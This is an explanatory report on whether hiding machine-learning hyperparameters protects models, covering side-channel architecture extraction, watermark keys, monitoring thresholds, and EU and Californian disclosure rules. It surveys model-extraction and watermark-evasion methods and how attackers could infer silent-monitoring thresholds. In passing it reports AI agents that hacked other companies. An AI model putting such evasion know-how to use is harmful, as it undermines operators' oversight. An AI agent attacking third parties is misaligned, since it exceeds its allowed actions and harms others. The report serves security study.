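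Neural networks are vulnerable to this because different layers make the hardware do different amounts and kinds of work. A convolutional layer, for example, slides small grids of weights called filters across an image. If it has 32 filters, it does twice as much arithmetic as it would with 16, so it normally takes longer.

Timing alone may not distinguish one set of hyperparameters from another. For a black-and-white image, 16 filters of 3 × 3 weights need 144 multiplications at each position, and so do nine filters of 4 × 4. An attacker can get more information from the shape of the chip's electromagnetic signal, which rises and falls as the chip calculates and fetches data from memory.

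Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, used these signals to copy the architecture of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running neural networks on small devices. Their method works through the model one layer at a time:

1. The attacker records the chip's signal while it runs the target model.
2. They run about 5,500 versions of the first layer on the chip, each with different settings, and record those signals too.
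3. They keep the version whose signal best matches the start of the target's.
4. They add a second layer, try all the options for that, and continue until they reach the end of the recording.

Searching one layer at a time is manageable because it needs only 11,000 recordings, whereas trying every combination of just two layers would take about 30 million.

Across 18 ready-made models, the attack recovered an average of 99.91% of the layer settings. The mistakes were small. In one model, for example, it found 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. However, the signals didn't always reveal how a model's branches connected where they joined, so the researchers assumed the attacker would guess this correctly. The 99.91% therefore doesn't mean the signals revealed almost the entire design.

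The attacker also has to hold a probe close to the chip, choose the model's inputs and run their own models on the same hardware. Each layer takes about three hours, so a 28-layer model would take three and a half days, and the largest model in the test, with 242 layers, would take a month. This might be practical for someone who has bought a product with the chip inside, but it's a poor way to attack a model in a guarded data centre.

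Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* that attackers no longer need to touch the hardware. Their system, ModelSpy, picks up signals from a graphics processor (GPU) with an antenna that fits in a backpack. They trained it on recordings of known models and tested it on 260 unseen architectures, using five consumer GPUs. From one metre away, it correctly identified 97.6% of layer types and 94.0% of layer hyperparameters.

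Accuracy falls with distance. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports accuracies of 86.7% and 81.7% at five metres. Walls made little difference, and the system identified layer types about 96% of the time through glass, wood or concrete.

The 97.6% figure overstates how complete the reconstruction is, because it counts moments in the recording, not layers. A layer that runs for a long time and is identified correctly can outweigh several short ones that ModelSpy misses. To correct ModelSpy's list of layers, an attacker would have to add, remove or change an average of 14 layers for every 100 in the real model, and 20 per 100 for ResNet-101.

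An imperfect copy may still be good enough for a transfer attack. According to Popular Science, attacks that used the reconstructed architecture came within an average of four percentage points of attacks designed with full knowledge of the real model. This suggests that not publishing the architecture would do little to stop an attacker who could get an antenna near the GPU. The result doesn't show how much knowing the architecture helped, which would require comparing these attacks with the best attack that didn't use it.

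The tests also used one consumer GPU at a time. A large language model usually runs on many processors at once, near others doing different work, and the signals from all these processors would probably be much harder to separate.

Operators can try to hide the signals with electromagnetic noise or decoy calculations, but the noise can disrupt Wi-Fi and the decoys slow the model down. Protected hardware isn't always enough either. Intel SGX enclaves are protected areas of a processor meant to keep a program's data secret from the rest of the machine. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) extracted model architectures from these enclaves by stepping through the program and measuring its delays.

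TPUXtract and ModelSpy don't recover a model's weights. They also can't recover its learning rate, optimiser or number of epochs, because the hardware doesn't use these settings when it runs a trained model.

### Which settings are easiest to recover?

The table lists settings roughly from easiest to hardest to recover. The order depends on the attacker, since someone with physical access to a device may find the layer sizes of the model running on it easier to recover than the hidden dimension of a model they can only query. The learning rate row refers to the loss-matching method of Pradhan and colleagues.

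| Setting | How an attacker can recover it | What they need | What the method can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Compare the target's answers with those of known models | About 100 queries and detailed scores | The weights, or a family the attacker hasn't considered |
| Hidden dimension | Count the independent directions in the logits | A bias feature or something similar, and $1 to $800 for the OpenAI models tested in 2024 | The number of layers, any weights before the last step, or the training settings |
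| Regularisation strength | Solve the zero-gradient equation | The training data, the algorithm and the weights | The architecture, learning rate or batch size |
| Layer types and sizes | Record the hardware's signals | The device itself, or an antenna within a few metres | The weights or training settings |
| Optimiser and batch size | Train a classifier on the answers of thousands of similar models | A target small enough to imitate cheaply | A reliable value, since the classifier is often wrong |
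| Learning rate | Match the target's losses | Similar data and hundreds of training runs | The exact value, or the right architecture if the attacker starts with the wrong one |
| Random seed | None of these methods | – | – |

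## Is keeping hyperparameters secret a sound defence?

Even if attackers can sometimes recover a setting, a developer might want to keep it private because some attackers won't bother to try. Many computer security specialists distrust security through obscurity, which means protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. The classic argument against it was about military codebooks.

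### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second, which became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

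Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines that make up the system, as opposed to the key. He thought this impractical because an army that gave many officers a secret codebook could lose it in any battle one of them fought in, so only the most senior commanders could safely have one. He wanted the war ministry to adopt a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. Officers who had studied code-breaking would also make fewer mistakes that give away a key.

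The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "The enemy knows the system," a line quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The principle is a rule for designing systems and doesn't oblige anyone to publish the design. A developer can follow it and still keep the learning rate private, as long as the model would be safe if the learning rate got out.

### Could a hyperparameter serve as a key?

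A good key is hard to guess, and its owner can hide it from the system's other users and replace it if it leaks. Most hyperparameters do badly on at least two of these criteria.

Suppose an attacker wants to know how a developer trained a small image classifier. They know that the developer chose from four activation functions, two filter sizes and seven learning rates. There were three options each for the number of convolutional layers, the number of other layers, the optimiser and the batch size. The developer also decided whether to use max-pooling and whether to use dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The number of possible configurations is:

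4 × 2 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 18,144

If all 18,144 configurations are equally likely, the secret has log₂(18,144), or about 14, bits of entropy. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker could try every configuration in less than 20 microseconds, but trying every key would take about 10²² years.

Testing a configuration takes much longer than that, because the attacker has to train a model with it. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes per model for CIFAR-10. At that rate, testing all 18,144 configurations would take about 11 weeks on one machine or 18 hours on 100. For a large language model, a search like this would be far too expensive.

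But attackers rarely need to search every combination, because some configurations are much more likely than others. If 30% of developers leave everything at its default, an attacker who guesses the defaults first is right 30% of the time. The attacker may also be able to work out each setting separately, as Oh and colleagues did, which leaves 29 options to tell apart instead of 18,144 combinations. And unlike a key, which is normally useless if one bit is wrong, a guess at the hyperparameters can be useful without being exactly right. A shadow model with the wrong optimiser can work almost as well as one with the right optimiser.

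A developer could make the settings harder to guess by choosing them at random, but the model would usually be worse. A cryptographic key can be chosen at random because every possible value works equally well, whereas only some learning rates train a good model, and anyone who knows the field has a fair idea which. In Zimmer and Karame's experiment, the unusually low learning rate that helped the model resist transfer attacks also lowered its accuracy by 12 points.

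A leaked setting can also be hard to replace. Developers can't change a finished model's learning rate or architecture without retraining it. They can change a decision threshold in seconds, but this also changes how many mistakes the system makes. If a spam filter's threshold leaks and the developer lowers it, the filter will block more genuine email.

### A watermark with a published method

Some defence settings do work as keys. SynthID-Text is a watermark that Google uses to mark text from its Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published how it works. For each new token:

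1. The system combines the watermarking key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed.
2. The seed determines several scoring functions. Each one gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
3. The language model draws a set of candidate tokens in the usual way, and these compete in a knockout tournament. In each pair, the token with the higher score goes through, and a random draw settles ties. Each round uses a different scoring function.
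4. The winner becomes the next token.

To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores and averages them. Watermarked text tends to have a higher average.

Suppose there is only one round, between two different tokens, each equally likely to score 0 or 1. The winner scores 0 only if both tokens do, so it scores 1 about 75% of the time. Over 200 tokens, watermarked text would average about 0.75, while ordinary text would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the two are easy to tell apart. But someone with the wrong key would calculate different scores and get an average of about 0.5 for the watermarked text too.

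Dathathri and colleagues also published their experimental settings, including the four-token window and the usual number of rounds (30). According to Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit*, the published work includes analyses of how different settings affect performance. None of this lets an outsider calculate the scores without the key. If the key leaked, Google could switch to a new one without retraining Gemini, because the watermark affects only how the system picks tokens, but anyone with the old key could still forge the old watermark.

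Even without the key, an attacker can try to remove the watermark by rewriting the text. They might also learn which words the watermark favours by collecting enough answers, because under a given key the same four tokens always lead to the same scores. If they knew the window was four tokens long, they would know which patterns to look for. Publishing the window length could therefore help an attacker a little, but much less than publishing the key.

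### Random seeds in other defences

Suppose an image classifier crops each image in one of 16 ways, chosen at random, before classifying it. An attacker has an altered image that fools the classifier with four of the 16 crops. The image works 25% of the time if the attacker doesn't know the random seed. Knowing the seed lets them predict the next crop and submit the image only when it will work, which raises their success rate to 100%.

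Publishing the list of crops is less dangerous than publishing the seed. An attacker could use the list to design an image that works with more of the 16 crops, but still wouldn't know which one was coming next.

The seed has to be long and random to be worth hiding. Programmers often use 0 or 42, which are as easy to guess as a default learning rate. A secret seed also doesn't stop the attacker from trying again. An attacker with a 25% chance of success on each attempt has a 94% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

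The seed for a training run determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. It is little use by itself, but someone who also had the training data, code and all other settings could in principle repeat the run and get the same weights, if their hardware behaved in the same way. A developer who publishes everything else about a closed model should think carefully before adding the seed.

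### The Proofpoint case

The spam filter from earlier shows why a filter's scores can be more sensitive than its threshold. After training, it scored each email as 3.4 × links + 0.2. A spammer who can see the scores, not just whether each email gets through, can work out the whole model from two emails. An email with one link scores 3.6 and one with two links scores 7.0, so w is 7.0 − 3.6 = 3.4 and b is 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2.

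In 2019, researchers used scores in this way to copy a commercial spam filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter's scores appeared in email headers, the technical information sent with each message. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how someone could collect the scores, train a copy of the filter on them and study the copy to write emails that would get better scores.

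Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) confirms that the weakness affected every version of its Email Protection product, but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint argued that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a newer detection engine that updated in real time and separately for each recipient, so an attacker couldn't copy it from a batch of old scores.

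These are plausible reasons, but Proofpoint was defending its own product, and its response gives no figures for how many emails a copy could help attackers get past the whole system.

Keeping the filter's hyperparameters secret wouldn't have prevented the copying, because the researchers trained their copy on the filter's scores. Removing the scores from the email headers would have taken away that training data, and Proofpoint told customers they could do this without making the product less effective. This is a much better defence than hiding a learning rate, which also keeps that information from people with a good reason to want it.

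### Swire's model of when hiding helps

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Swire (2001) tried to explain why soldiers value secrecy so much more than computer security experts do. His main example is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first intruder, but if that intruder survives or has friends watching, later intruders will walk around it. Whether hiding something helps therefore depends on how many attempts attackers get, how much they learn from each, and whether they share it.

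In another of Swire's examples, a software designer leaves 12 ways to break into a program and puts traps on 11 of them that make the program freeze permanently. An attacker with one copy of the program and one attempt has an 8% chance of success. An attacker who can get more copies and remembers which paths had traps will succeed within 12 attempts, and in 6.5 on average. Twelve attackers with one copy each can do just as well if they share what they learn.

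The defender can make what an attacker has already learned useless by changing the system. If the designer moved the traps at random after every attempt, each attempt would be like the first. But with only 12 paths, an attacker would still have a 65% chance of getting through at least once in 12 attempts. Changing a 128-bit key works much better. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) explores a related idea, in which the system learns an attacker's methods from their queries and adapts to them.

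Swire made an exception for surveillance. An intruder who falls into a pit finds out where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera may never know it was there. For AI systems, this suggests treating two kinds of threshold differently. If a filter blocks every email that scores 8 or more, spammers can find the threshold by experiment. If an operator quietly investigates any account that sends more than a certain number of suspicious queries, attackers can't easily tell when they have exceeded that number. They may work it out once the operator starts closing accounts, but that takes longer and they lose accounts in the process.

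Swire's model also considers how disclosure affects defenders. Openness can make a system more secure over time, because attacks push its designers to fix flaws. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which summarises his 2004 article, whether to disclose something depends on how much this would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, for example by teaching them how to fix a weakness. Publishing a watermarking key would help attackers and do almost nothing for defenders, while publishing the number of layers in a model that anyone can download would make little difference to either.

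Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) argued that Swire's model is hard to apply reliably, because it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn and a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard. This is a serious problem for hyperparameters, since developers can easily overlook ways to recover them. Before 2024, few people would have expected a language model's answers to reveal its exact hidden dimension.

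In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's view of how attacks work. In Aitel's experience, attackers mostly study their own copy of a program, which they can reset as often as they like without the defender knowing. He accepted a few exceptions, including attacks on web applications.

A downloadable model fits Aitel's description well, since the attacker can test it in private without limit. A closed model is more like a web application, and its operator can count queries. But an attacker who practises on a surrogate can make thousands of attempts that the operator never sees.

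### Does secrecy raise costs, buy time and add a layer?

Supporters of secrecy can accept all of this and still argue that hiding a setting is better than nothing, because it makes attacks take more effort, delays attackers long enough for the defender to respond, and adds an obstacle without weakening other defences.

Keeping hyperparameters secret does make some attacks more expensive. Hiding the learning rate and batch size made one membership inference attack need about 3.5 times as many models. Secrecy would add much less to the cost of copying a model, because attackers can predict good settings or do without them. The extra cost per attacker also falls if attackers share what they find. Working out one OpenAI model's hidden dimension cost $800, which would have been $8 each if 100 attackers had shared the cost and the result.

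Whether a delay is useful depends on how long the protected information matters and how soon the defender changes the system. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because military orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy had broken one message, they could immediately read every later message that used the same key.

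Both replies apply to hyperparameters. A delay of a few hours could ruin a spam campaign, but someone trying to find out who was in a medical dataset can wait. Once an attacker has worked out a model's learning rate, that value stays correct for as long as the model is in use. Proofpoint could argue that delay mattered because it changed its spam rules every five minutes, but a developer who keeps the same model for a year benefits from the delay only once.

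Keeping hyperparameters secret is worthwhile as an extra layer of defence if it has no downsides and nobody relies on it. Suppose a filter stops 90 out of 100 attacks even when attackers know everything about it except its weights. If hiding its hyperparameters stops another two, eight attacks get through instead of ten, and a leak only brings the number back to ten. But if the developer relies on secrecy and chooses a weaker filter that stops only 85, 13 attacks get through while the hyperparameters are secret and 15 once they leak.

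Extra layers of defence may become more valuable as attacks become more automated. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, used a mathematical model to study large numbers of AI attackers that vary their attempts or learn from earlier ones. He found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset much larger increases on the attackers' side. But a hidden hyperparameter is a poor extra layer, because one leak removes it for all attackers at once.

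The table shows how well the three premises hold for different settings. The entries are judgements from the evidence so far.

| Hidden setting | Raises the attacker's cost? | Buys useful time? | Adds a dependable layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture of a closed model | Somewhat, if the attacker can't infer it | Rarely, since it changes only with a new model | No |
| Learning rate and batch size | Yes for membership inference, but hardly for copying | Rarely, for the same reason | No |
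| Temperature and other inference settings | Hardly, since users can often see or set them | Rarely | No |
| Threshold for blocking inputs | Hardly, if attackers can test it | Only if it changes often | No |
| Threshold for silent monitoring | Yes, while attackers can't see its effects | Yes | Partly, until attackers work it out |
| Watermarking key or defence seed | Yes, if it is long and random | Yes, and the owner can replace it | Yes, against attacks that need it |

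### What testers and users lose

Secrecy can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Outside testers need to know how a defence works to design an attack that suits it. Without that information, they may try a standard attack, see it fail and conclude that the system is safe.

In the experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, a tester who didn't know about the defence and picked an ordinary surrogate would have missed four-fifths of the damage from one of the stronger attacks. A determined attacker has more time than most testers and a stronger reason to keep trying surrogates.

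Users can also inherit weaknesses they can't see, as Müller and colleagues warn about base models. Suppose a company buys a filter that reads only the first 500 words of each document. If the supplier doesn't disclose this limit, the company won't know it needs another check for longer documents. An attacker can discover the limit by sending a few long documents, so secrecy hides it from the company for longer than from the attacker.

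In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) list peer review and auditability among the benefits of open-source models, and exposure of vulnerabilities among the risks. They conclude that openness is still worthwhile. Their slides cover whole models, including the weights, which give attackers far more than hyperparameters do. If openness is worthwhile even then, publishing hyperparameters alone should be easier to justify.

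Testing doesn't always require publishing the settings, since a developer could give them to selected testers in confidence. It also doesn't require developers to disclose their keys. Researchers can test SynthID-Text with a key they create, so Google can keep its own key secret without hindering them.

### The price of opacity

Hiding a rule can also backfire when honest people are trying to meet it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, looking at systems such as credit scoring, where applicants change their behaviour to get a better result. Some changes, such as holding several credit cards, don't help predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. A bank can allow for this by setting a stricter rule, but it has to predict how applicants will respond.

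Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the extra error the bank makes when applicants have to guess the rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's real rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. The first term is the share of applicants the bank gets wrong when they respond to their guess. The second is the share it gets wrong when they know the real rule. A positive difference means the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

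Suppose a bank has 100 applicants with credit scores from 0 to 99, one at each score. Only those with 50 or more will repay. Any applicant can add up to 20 points by gaming the system, and will do so if they think it will get them a loan. The bank therefore sets its cut-off at 70. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone who starts with 50 or more can reach 70 and nobody else can, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and to no one who won't.

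Now the bank hides the cut-off, and applicants guess from their friends' results that it is 68. Those who start between 50 and 67 raise their scores only to 68, and those with 68 or 69 think their scores are already high enough. The bank turns down all 20 of them, although they would all have repaid. The guess was wrong about only two scores, 68 and 69, but the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

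If applicants guess too high, the damage is smaller. With a guess of 72, those who start at 50 or 51 think the cut-off is out of reach and don't try, so the bank wrongly rejects two people. The others still get their loans, but many game more than they needed to.

Secrecy can also help the bank. Suppose it makes no allowance for gaming and sets the cut-off at 50. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone from 30 upwards gets a loan, including 20 people who won't repay. If it hides the cut-off and applicants guess 48, those 20 people fall short and the bank makes no mistakes. The price of opacity is then minus 20 points. Secrecy helped because the rule didn't allow for gaming and the applicants happened to guess too low. If they had guessed 52, secrecy would have prevented only two of the 20 mistakes.

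Ghalme and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees a positive price. Let E be the share of applicants whose result changes when the bank hides the rule. Everyone in this group would have got a loan under the published rule and doesn't under the hidden one. Secrecy can correct at most the mistakes that the bank was already making, err(f, f), and all the other changes are new mistakes. So:

price of opacity ≥ E − 2 × err(f, f)

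The price is therefore certain to be positive if E is more than twice the bank's error rate with a published rule. The first example meets this condition, since E is 20% and the error rate is zero. The example with the weak rule doesn't, because E and the error rate are both 20%.

Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, an online lending platform. They simulated applicants who learned the rule from a limited number of other people's results. Keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. With few results to learn from, about half of the qualified applicants who would have been approved under a published rule were rejected. People with few connections on the platform were especially disadvantaged.

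The experiment counted a decision as a mistake if it disagreed with the platform's own risk rating, not with whether the borrower repaid. It also assumed that the lender designed its rule for applicants who would know it, then kept the rule secret. A lender that could predict what applicants would guess could choose a better rule, but Ghalme and colleagues consider this less realistic.

The price of opacity matters when honest people try to meet a threshold, as loan applicants do and as companies may do to keep their newsletters out of spam folders. It matters much less for a system that reads road signs, because no honest person alters a stop sign to get a better classification. It also isn't a reason for a bank to publish its model's learning rate, which wouldn't tell applicants what score they need.

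## What do laws and standards ask developers to disclose, and to whom?

A developer can publish a model's settings, give them only to customers who build products on the model, or give them to a regulator in confidence. The choice affects how easily an attacker can get them. Anyone can read a published learning rate, but to get one from a regulator's files, an attacker would have to break in or persuade someone to leak it. Customers may have to keep the settings confidential, but an attacker can sign up as a customer. Anthropic says the companies that copied Claude did this.

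Neither EU nor Californian law requires developers to publish a learning rate or batch size. Some technical standards let developers list such settings but don't require it. The legal texts mostly use broader terms, such as "design choices", and it isn't always clear which hyperparameters these cover.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, developers must prepare one set of documentation for companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, and another for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The authorities and the AI Office receive their set only if they request it. Developers must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

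*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the regulators' version, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the computing power used, and the "key design choices" and the reasons for them. The word "hyperparameter" doesn't appear. An optimiser would probably count as part of the training method. A learning rate might count as a key design choice or as one of the "other relevant details related to the training", but a developer could reasonably argue that it is neither.

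The annex also covers "the relevance of the different parameters", without defining "parameters". The word more likely means settings, or the factors that a model takes into account, than weights. If it meant weights, a developer would have to explain billions of numbers, which nobody can do.

The customers' version, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is narrower. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, but not the training methods or design choices. This division is sensible because a company that buys a document filter needs to know how much of each document the filter reads, but can use it without knowing the learning rate.

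### Confidentiality, and the exemption for open models

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

An attacker therefore learns nothing from a disclosure to a regulator unless the information leaks. An archive of many developers' training details would be a tempting target, and the rule about deleting data helps keep it small.

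Developers don't have to prepare either set of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They still have to publish the summary of training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones.

Developers who qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 53 of the EU AI Act don't have to describe their training methods to anyone. A regulator could therefore know more about how a closed model was trained than about how an open one was. Many open-weight developers already keep their training settings private, and Article 53 doesn't require most of them to disclose those settings.

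### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes are short, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, include a form with boxes showing who may see each item. These are the items closest to hyperparameters:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |
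| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training process | About 400 words | About 400 words | No |
| Reasons for training choices | About 200 words | About 200 words | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |

The form gives "a transformer architecture" as its example of an architecture description. Nearly every large language model is a transformer, so an attacker who signed up as a customer would learn nothing from such an answer.

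The sample answer for the training item goes further. It gives the optimiser, Adam, and the number of epochs, which is one for the main stage of training and ten for a later stage that uses human preferences. So the form covers some hyperparameters, although it doesn't use that term. The sample leaves out the learning rate and batch size, so a developer who gave the same level of detail wouldn't disclose them even to the AI Office.

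The AI Office could roughly guess a model's learning rate and batch size from its numbers of parameters and training tokens. The form's examples include a model with 73 billion parameters and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. For that combination, the formulas by Li and colleagues would give a learning rate of about 0.00036 and a batch size of about 19 million tokens. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, as it was for Yandex's model. Customers would see only that the model had between 50 and 100 billion parameters, and they wouldn't see the number of tokens.

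Customers can also request more information they need to understand what the model can and can't do. Developers who have signed the code normally have 14 days to provide it, but they can still protect trade secrets. Oliver and Bommasani encourage developers to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but the code doesn't oblige them to.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Both must still meet the AI Act's documentation rules and show in some other way that they do.

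### Enforcement and postponed rules

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documentation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). So it could ask for a learning rate that a developer's form left out, if it needed the number for its work.

The European Commission can also request access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't enough. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December. They would concern AI agents that hacked other companies, not missing documentation.

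High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration, have their own documentation rules. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation must cover, including the system's key design choices, its "main classification choices" and any trade-offs the developer made to comply with the Act. A hiring tool's cutoff score for rejecting applicants could well count as a classification choice.

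These rules don't apply yet because an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

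Even then, this documentation will be for the authorities, not the public. A rejected applicant won't learn the hiring tool's threshold from it, so it won't reduce the "price of opacity" that Ghalme and colleagues measured. The rules are most secretive for police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop certain high-risk systems themselves. These authorities keep the documentation on their own premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

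### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and relies much more on publication. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish a report that gives its release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

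Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and publish a framework for managing those risks. None of these disclosures has to include the architecture or training settings, so a company can comply without publishing any hyperparameters.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they have removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

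Since the law doesn't require developers to disclose hyperparameters, they will rarely need to redact them. The exception might be a defence setting, such as the number of dangerous requests that triggers an investigation of an account. A company's framework could describe how it monitors accounts but redact that number. Outside testers would then know that a threshold had been withheld. Under a need-to-know rule like the BSI's, they might not know this, because a developer can leave something out without mentioning it.

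In the EU, a developer may have to give a regulator details that it keeps from the public. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of certain risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone outside the company how they trained their models.

### A draft standard for public documentation

In the United States, NIST is drafting a voluntary standard that mentions hyperparameters by name. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides a template for describing a model to the public. NIST took comments on the draft until September and plans to submit a final version to international standards bodies.

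The template requires enough information to identify the model and leaves most of the rest to the developer. A more detailed version recommends a section on training, but its entry for training procedures and hyperparameters is optional, as is the entry for the architecture. A developer could therefore follow the standard by describing the training data without disclosing any hyperparameters.

Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation can help attackers misuse or compromise a model, and that the likelihood depends on how detailed it is. They advise "careful judgment" about information that is useful to both attackers and legitimate readers. Like the BSI's advice, this is reasonable but hard to apply to a particular setting.

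The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so it doesn't cover the separate filters that many companies run on a model's answers. This excludes the filters' thresholds, some of which are among the few hyperparameters that may be worth hiding. But it also means that users may not learn that a filter exists or what it is supposed to catch.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products use that component. Several governments want similar lists for AI that also include models and datasets.

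In 2026, the BSI published the G7 cybersecurity working group's guidance on such lists. Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* describes seven groups of information. One covers models, including their architecture, training methods, versions, limitations and dependencies. Another covers security measures, including defenses against adversarial examples. "Training methods" could mean anything from one sentence to a full list of settings.

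Version 3 of SPDX, an open standard for writing bills of materials, has a field called "hyperparameter", where a developer can record a setting's name and value, such as a learning rate of 0.001. Another field records the decision threshold used for a reported performance figure. Both fields are optional, and filling them in doesn't oblige the developer to publish the bill of materials.

In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration responded to the common objection that a bill of materials for ordinary software helps attackers find a product's weaknesses. It argued that attackers can usually manage without the list, that defenders benefit more from it, and that a company can share it privately.

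Suppose researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular downloadable model, and products built on the model inherit it. A company with 200 AI products could search its bills of materials and within minutes find the 12 that use the model. Without bills of materials, the search might take weeks. An attacker who had them could also find the 12 products, but might find several without them by testing which products behave like the flawed model. If the company shares its bills of materials only with its customers, it keeps most of the benefit and makes the attacker's search harder.

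This reply works less well for hyperparameters. Security teams have no catalogue of flaws that affect every model trained at a learning rate of 0.001, so recording the learning rate wouldn't help them find vulnerable products. The record is useful mainly for reproducing or checking the training. The objection is also weaker, because an attacker learns much less from the learning rate than from the name of a downloadable base model.

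The entries on security measures probably need the most care. Fenaux and colleagues found that attackers gain only a little from knowing whether a model has a defence, but a detailed bill of materials could also reveal which defence it is and how the developer configured it. The bill could name the kind of defence, so that customers know what protection they have, and leave out any seeds or keys.

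### Guidance that favours disclosing less

OWASP lists hyperparameters, along with training data and model parameters, among the assets a security programme should protect. It advises limiting technical details under a control called DISCRETE, which is meant to make it harder for attackers to choose and tailor their attacks. The evidence for the control's three examples is uneven.

- Minimise technical details in the model's output. This has the best support. Proofpoint's scores let researchers copy its spam filter, and OpenAI's log-probabilities helped researchers calculate the hidden dimensions of its models.
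- Consider the risk before publishing technical articles. Zhang and colleagues did infer settings from published charts, but the evidence that this improved their attack is weak.
- Take into account that attackers are less familiar with some kinds of model. An unfamiliar model might slow down an attacker who relies on ready-made surrogates, but the advantage disappears once attackers learn about it. The developer's own security staff and outside testers will probably know less about it too.

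OWASP adds that developers must weigh this control against a separate one on transparency, aiming to minimise information that helps attackers "while being transparent". It doesn't explain how to do that for a particular setting. It does suggest catching attackers by planting fake documentation that leads them to a decoy system. Like Swire's hidden camera, this works only while the intruder doesn't know about it.

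In its ATLAS database, MITRE also recommends limiting what organisations publish about their models and data. It goes further by suggesting that they consider withholding researchers' names and department structures, since an attacker could use these to infer which techniques a company uses. Withholding them would be a serious drawback for a company that wants to publish research or recruit researchers.

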